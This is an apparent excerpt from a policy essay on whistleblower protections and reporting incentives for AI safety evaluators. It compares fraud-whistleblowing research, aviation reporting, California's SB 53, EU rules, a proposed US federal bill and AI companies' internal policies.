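The objection is stronger against some designs than others. An AI company would lose few engineers by having someone outside the launch rate its evaluators, or by paying for well-supported findings, because neither change reduces anyone's pay. It could also afford to pay a small group of evaluators generously in cash. Cutting all its engineers' equity or deferring their bonuses for years would be much harder if other companies didn't do the same.

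Companies can't easily solve this by agreeing to pay less equity, because agreements between employers about pay can break competition law. A government could impose the same rule on all of them, as bank regulators do for banks. A rule that covered only evaluators and the executives who approve releases would be easier to keep than a rule for all engineers, because companies could still compete freely for everyone else. However, executives would probably resist it the most.

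## Do legal protection and rewards bring more concerns to light?

An AI company with a well-designed pay plan can still fire an evaluator for an unwelcome result, or drop the plan a year later. Laws against retaliation limit how the company can punish her, and a few laws also provide rewards for people whose reports lead to a penalty. Most of the evidence on whether either approach works comes from fraud cases, because they leave court records and sums of money that researchers can count.

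### Who exposes corporate fraud?

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, using roughly 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed each one. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the frauds, compared with 10 per cent for auditors and 7 per cent for the Securities and Exchange Commission. Dyck and colleagues attribute this partly to access, because staff come across evidence in their normal work that an outsider would have to look for. An AI evaluator has the same advantage over a regulator.

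Of the 17 employees who gave their names, 82 per cent alleged that their company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their responsibilities. This is a small sample, and it leaves out the 45 per cent of employee-exposed cases in which the employee stayed anonymous.

After the Enron and WorldCom scandals, the US Congress tried to protect employees who report fraud through the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that this protection had any effect, but their data covered only about two years under the new law, so they could easily have missed a small effect. Over the same period, the share of frauds that auditors exposed rose from 6 to 24 per cent, after a new professional standard gave them more responsibility for detecting fraud. The scandals alone may have made auditors more careful. But if the standard caused the rise, giving AI evaluators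 an explicit duty to question test results might bring more concerns to light than promising them protection.

Money seems to have mattered more than protection. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue a company that has defrauded the US government and keep 15 to 30 per cent of what the government recovers. These lawsuits are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds in healthcare and 14 per cent in other industries. Employees in the sample who won these lawsuits collected $46.7 million on average.

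Going by the percentages, only about two dozen of the frauds were in healthcare, so the 41 per cent is roughly ten cases. Healthcare staff may also find fraud easier to recognise, although the difference remained after Dyck and colleagues allowed for several industry characteristics.

### Do cash awards attract weak claims?

Critics of awards expect them to produce baseless accusations and to draw staff away from their employers' reporting channels. *Proposed Amendments to the False Claims Act* (2020), from the US Chamber of Commerce's Institute for Legal Reform, recommends limiting the award to 10 per cent for anyone who sues without first reporting internally.

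Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021) tested both objections in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, using more than 5,000 lawsuits under the False Claims Act. Federal appeals courts had issued rulings at different times that raised the rewards whistleblowers could expect, but only in their own regions. Dey and colleagues compared the courts bound by each ruling with courts elsewhere. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of industries, because the judges didn't choose regions according to how much fraud employees were reporting there.

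After these rulings, whistleblowers filed 6.9 per cent more lawsuits. The Department of Justice investigated each one for 36.5 per cent longer on average. The proportion of lawsuits it joined rose by about 3 per cent, as did the proportion that ended in a settlement. If the extra claims had been mostly baseless, the department would probably have dismissed them quickly. The share of whistleblowers who had reported internally before suing did not fall.

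The rulings made an already generous law somewhat more generous, so they can't show what would happen in an industry that introduced awards for the first time. Dey and colleagues also saw only concerns that became lawsuits, so they couldn't tell whether larger awards changed the number of problems that staff raised and settled inside the company.

Awards may also prevent some misconduct. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 offers whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in securities cases when those penalties exceed $1 million. Research by Philip Berger and Heemin Lee, as reported by Chicago Booth, found that this provision reduced the likelihood of corporate financial fraud by 12 to 22 per cent.

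Dey and colleagues also found that, by the whistleblowers' own account in the lawsuits, more than a third lost their jobs and only 21 per cent suffered no retaliation. Companies opened an internal investigation in 6 per cent of cases. But among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average one found work within about a year, and 52 per cent moved to a job at least as good as the old one. Whistleblowers earned up to $6,500 a year less than similar colleagues at the same companies, even ten years later. Their expected award was about $140,000, which would more than cover ten years of that loss.

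The income figures are rough, because Dey and colleagues used the median income of each whistleblower's neighbourhood. A large pay cut would hardly affect the figures if the whistleblower didn't move house. The sums are also far smaller than those at stake at frontier AI companies. An expected award of $140,000 is about 2 per cent of the $6 million in unvested equity held by the engineer in the earlier examples.

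### Hotlines and the number of reports

Most concerns never reach a court. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 listed American companies, using records from a firm that runs internal whistleblowing systems. Companies whose staff used these systems more faced fewer serious lawsuits and paid smaller settlements. According to *Internal Auditor*, they also received fewer and smaller government fines.

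*Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (Stubben and Welch, 2018), a summary of the research, argues that a high number of reports is a sign that managers are trying to deal with problems early. If so, a company that treats a rising number of safety concerns as bad news would make the same mistake as a mine that pays a bonus for few injuries. But the data can't establish that the reports prevented lawsuits. Well-run companies may simply have both trusted hotlines and fewer reasons to be sued.

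Fast-growing companies and those with weak internal controls were less likely to use their reporting systems actively. Frontier AI companies are growing very fast, so outsiders can infer little about whether staff trust a hotline from the fact that the company has one.

### What pilots get for reporting their own mistakes

Aviation has a reporting system that pays nothing and relies on confidentiality and limited immunity. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly avoided a crash. They told their airline, but the warning didn't reach TWA's pilots. The FAA then set up a national reporting programme. Pilots were wary of confessing to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which cannot punish them,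 began receiving the reports instead.

NASA removes names and other identifying details from reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System before sharing what it has learned. A pilot who accidentally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation some other way. The FAA can still put the violation on record. The immunity doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations, or anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The system has received more than two million reports since 1976, but nobody can say how many accidents they prevented.

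Immunity gives people a reason to report their own errors, which ordinary whistleblower laws rarely do. An evaluator who discovers that her earlier safety score was wrong is in much the same position as a pilot who has flown at the wrong altitude. But the pilot's immunity, which is from the regulator, would help the evaluator less because she mainly fears her employer. Removing names from reports would also protect her less, because perhaps three people know that someone rewrote the tests for a particular model, while thousands of pilots might make the same mistake at the same airport.

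### California's law

SB 53, the California law on frontier AI, gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", whose jobs include assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that this definition could cover much of a company's staff or only a few members of its safety team, and that a court may have to decide. The law does not cover contractors, who often test models.

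The harm must exceed 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. It must also come from a single incident in which a model helps someone make a weapon of mass destruction, escapes control, or commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. Harm from a cyberattack that a person carried out with a model's help would not qualify, however large the attack. LawAI contrasts these requirements with New York's whistleblower law, which covers significant danger to even one person.

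Any employee can report a breach of the law itself, whether or not she works on safety. This option may be more useful to our evaluator, because a large developer breaks the law if it fails to follow its own published safety framework. If the company promises in that framework to run reliable tests before a release, then releases the model knowing the tests were unreliable, she may have a protected complaint without having to predict 50 deaths.

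Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reporting concerns. The company must tell the person who made a report each month what it has done in response. Every quarter, it must share the reports with its officers and directors, withholding each report from anyone accused in it. A concern could therefore reach the board without passing through the managers responsible for the launch.

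If the company retaliates, the California Legislature's text makes it fairly easy for the employee to bring a case. She only has to show that her report contributed to the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action anyway for legitimate reasons. A court can also order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and must consider whether the retaliation would frighten her colleagues.

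The state can fine an employer at most $10,000 for each act of retaliation, a trivial sum for a frontier AI company, so the main deterrent is a lawsuit by the employee. The law offers no award for reporting, but a court can make the company pay the employee's legal fees if she wins.

From January 2027, the state's Attorney General must publish anonymised annual figures on reports received from covered employees. These will be among the first official data on how often AI staff take such concerns to an outside authority. As with companies' own counts, a low number wouldn't prove that staff have few concerns.

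### Europe's rules

The European Union's AI Act relies on a general law, the Whistleblowing Directive, to protect people who report infringements. eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* explains that this protection did not automatically apply to such reports until 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the European Commission gained the power on the same day to investigate developers of general-purpose models, demand access to the models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

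The directive protects more people than California's law does, including contractors, suppliers, job applicants and those who help a whistleblower. It also protects some disclosures to the press, for instance when an authority has failed to act in time or the public is in imminent danger. The Commission's AI Office has an online tool for whistleblowers and aims to report back within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

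These rules cover reports of infringements, so a danger that breaks no law may fall outside them. The AI Act narrows this gap by requiring developers of the most capable models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks, so a misleading safety test could be an infringement. However, the directive depends on national laws, and according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be late in applying it to AI. It may also do little for an evaluator whose employer and contract are in California. Dey and colleagues note that the directive doesn't require member states to offer awards.

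### The proposed federal law

The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a bill that U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced with bipartisan support in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for a danger to qualify. Workers could report to a regulator, the Attorney General, Congress or a manager with authority to act, and no contract could take away their rights. Those who won a case would get their jobs back, twice their lost pay, and damages.

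The bill was still in committee in June 2026 (Legisletter, *S. 1792*). That month, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). A broader draft, the Great American AI Act, contains its own version of these protections. None of these appears to have become law by early December. In October, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, 2026) announced another bill, which would protect whistleblowers at any company that the Federal Trade Commission oversees.

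The Grassley bill protects reports of a "failure to appropriately respond" to a danger, rather than reports of the danger itself. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act Suggestions & Policy Analysis* that an employee would have to argue both that the danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. An employer could defend itself by pointing to almost any response, however superficial. Read literally, the bill might not cover our evaluator's first report to her manager, since the company would not yet have had a chance to respond. If he promised to look into the result after the launch, she would have to argue that this was not an appropriate response.

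Gitau and colleagues work for groups that campaign for stronger protection, including AIWI, but the wording of the bill supports their reading. They also want the bill to cover staff of outside evaluation organisations and to stop employers from retaliating through an employee's visa. An engineer whose right to live in the United States depends on her job could lose that right as well as her equity.

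How far these laws would protect the evaluator depends on what she reports:

| What she reports | California | European Union | Grassley bill, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test is unreliable, but she can't identify a specific danger | Only if a law is broken | Only if EU law is broken | Only if federal law is broken |
| A flaw could kill ten people | Only if a law is broken | Only if EU law is broken | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately |
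| The model could help someone make a weapon that kills thousands | Yes, if assessing such risks is part of her job | Only if EU law is broken | Yes, if the company fails to respond appropriately |

In each case, a reasonable belief is generally enough, even if she turns out to be wrong. But her position four days before the release is the one in the top row.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI's policy covers her more clearly than any of these laws. It defines an AI safety concern as any good-faith concern that the company's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Its examples include "gaps in alignment, red-teaming, or launch processes" (red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model misbehave). She wouldn't have to show that anyone had broken a law or that a particular number of people might die.

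In its policy, OpenAI sets no timetable for handling safety concerns and promises only to tell the employee when the review has ended. For suspected misconduct, by contrast, it aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally provides an update within 30 days. It may also check for retaliation a month or so after the investigation closes. With four days left before the launch, the review of her safety concern could easily finish too late. If the concern met the threshold in California's law and she used the anonymous channel, she would at least be entitled to monthly updates.

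The law also limits the policy's exception for "performance management". OpenAI decides internally whether a poor rating was honest feedback or punishment. But if the employee showed in a California court that a protected report had contributed to the rating, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have given her the same rating without the report. Few people are likely to sue over a mediocre rating, though, so the company's judgement will usually stand.

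OpenAI tells staff that they may go to a regulator, a law enforcement agency or Congress without warning the company. When it published the policy in January 2026, OpenAI (2026) said it still distinguishes between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets, citing the technology's importance for national security. Confidentiality agreements forbid staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures. The policy lists leaks to the media and unauthorised disclosure to third parties as misconduct.

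A company needs some rule like this, but evidence about a model's safety is often confidential. To show that the tests are unreliable, the evaluator might have to reveal the test questions, the model's written reasoning or how the company trained it. She could give these to the Attorney General if her concern qualified. An outside safety researcher might understand the evidence better, but isn't the kind of authority the policy describes. The dispute over the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October was partly about which disclosures are allowed.

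Anthropic has published a narrower policy. AIWI reports that it covers suspected breaches of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards Anthropic has promised for more capable models. Other misconduct falls under policies that were not public when AIWI did its review. The policy's reporting channel seems open to outside research partners and evaluation organisations as well as staff, which goes further than California's law or the Grassley bill. Anthropic also describes an emergency alert system and a general forum for suggesting safety improvements. An evaluator whose result showed no breach of the Responsible Scaling Policy would probably have to use the forum, where she might not be anonymous.

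Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a separate policy on AI safety concerns. Google's public code of conduct prohibits retaliation against workers who report possible breaches of the code, company policy or the law. This protection is not written for a researcher who thinks a lawful release is dangerous.

### Getting the equity back

Courts can restore a salary more easily than unvested equity. Gitau and colleagues describe the case law as thin and contested, because the value of equity in a private company is uncertain and an employee might have left before it vested. They cite a California case, *Shah v. Skillz*, which held that stock options are not wages.

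The uncertainty could be worth millions of dollars to one engineer. Suppose she earns $300,000 a year, has $6 million in equity that would vest evenly over three years, and wins her case under the Grassley bill two years after her dismissal. If back pay covers only salary, she receives double the $600,000 she lost, or $1.2 million, although $4 million of equity would have vested in that time. If it also covers equity, she receives double $4.6 million, or $9.2 million. A court might also award damages for the lost equity, but she can't count on this when she decides whether to speak. Sayidali and colleagues say the bill could remove much of the doubt with one sentence naming the loss of equity as a form of retaliation.

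They also want Congress to prohibit agreements that discourage reporting. The Grassley bill would stop a company from enforcing such an agreement against a whistleblower, but an employee who doesn't know this may stay quiet anyway. Under securities law, the Commission can penalise a company for the agreement itself, even if it silenced no one, and one such case in the 2024 financial year led to an $18 million penalty. A similar rule for AI would have applied to OpenAI's old exit agreements from the day the company wrote them. California already bars frontier developers from contracts that prevent covered employees from reporting the dangers its law describes.

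### Who would pay an AI whistleblower?

Neither California's law nor the Grassley bill offers an award. The National Whistleblower Center's *Pass the AI Whistleblower Protection Act* explains that AI staff may still qualify for one under Dodd-Frank if their company has broken securities law, for example by misleading investors about its technology. This has mattered more since Anthropic sold shares to the public in November. But the award depends on what the company told investors, so an evaluator who discovered a dangerous flaw could receive nothing, while a colleague who showed that the company had hidden it from shareholders might receive millions.

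Awards for reporting safety concerns would be harder to design than awards for reporting fraud. When an employee exposes a false bill, the government recovers money and can give her a share. If a warning stops a dangerous release, there is no penalty to share. Awards based on penalties would mostly pay for reports made after the company had broken the law, and perhaps after the harm had occurred.

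California's penalties would also be too small to fund large rewards. Breaking the transparency rules carries a maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, so even a 30 per cent share would be at most $300,000. That only equals what the engineer in the earlier example expects to lose from a five-point rise in her risk of dismissal, and she would receive it only if the state won its case. At the same rate, a European fine of €15 million could support an award of €4.5 million, if the EU decided to offer one.

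A government could instead pay a fixed sum for a well-supported warning, whether or not anyone had broken the law. It would then need experts who could tell a serious flaw from an exaggerated one without a court judgment. The False Claims Act evidence suggests that larger awards needn't bring many baseless claims, but those whistleblowers had to file lawsuits and prove that money was missing. Someone warning about what a model might do next year faces no comparable test, so weak claims could be a bigger problem than they have been with fraud.
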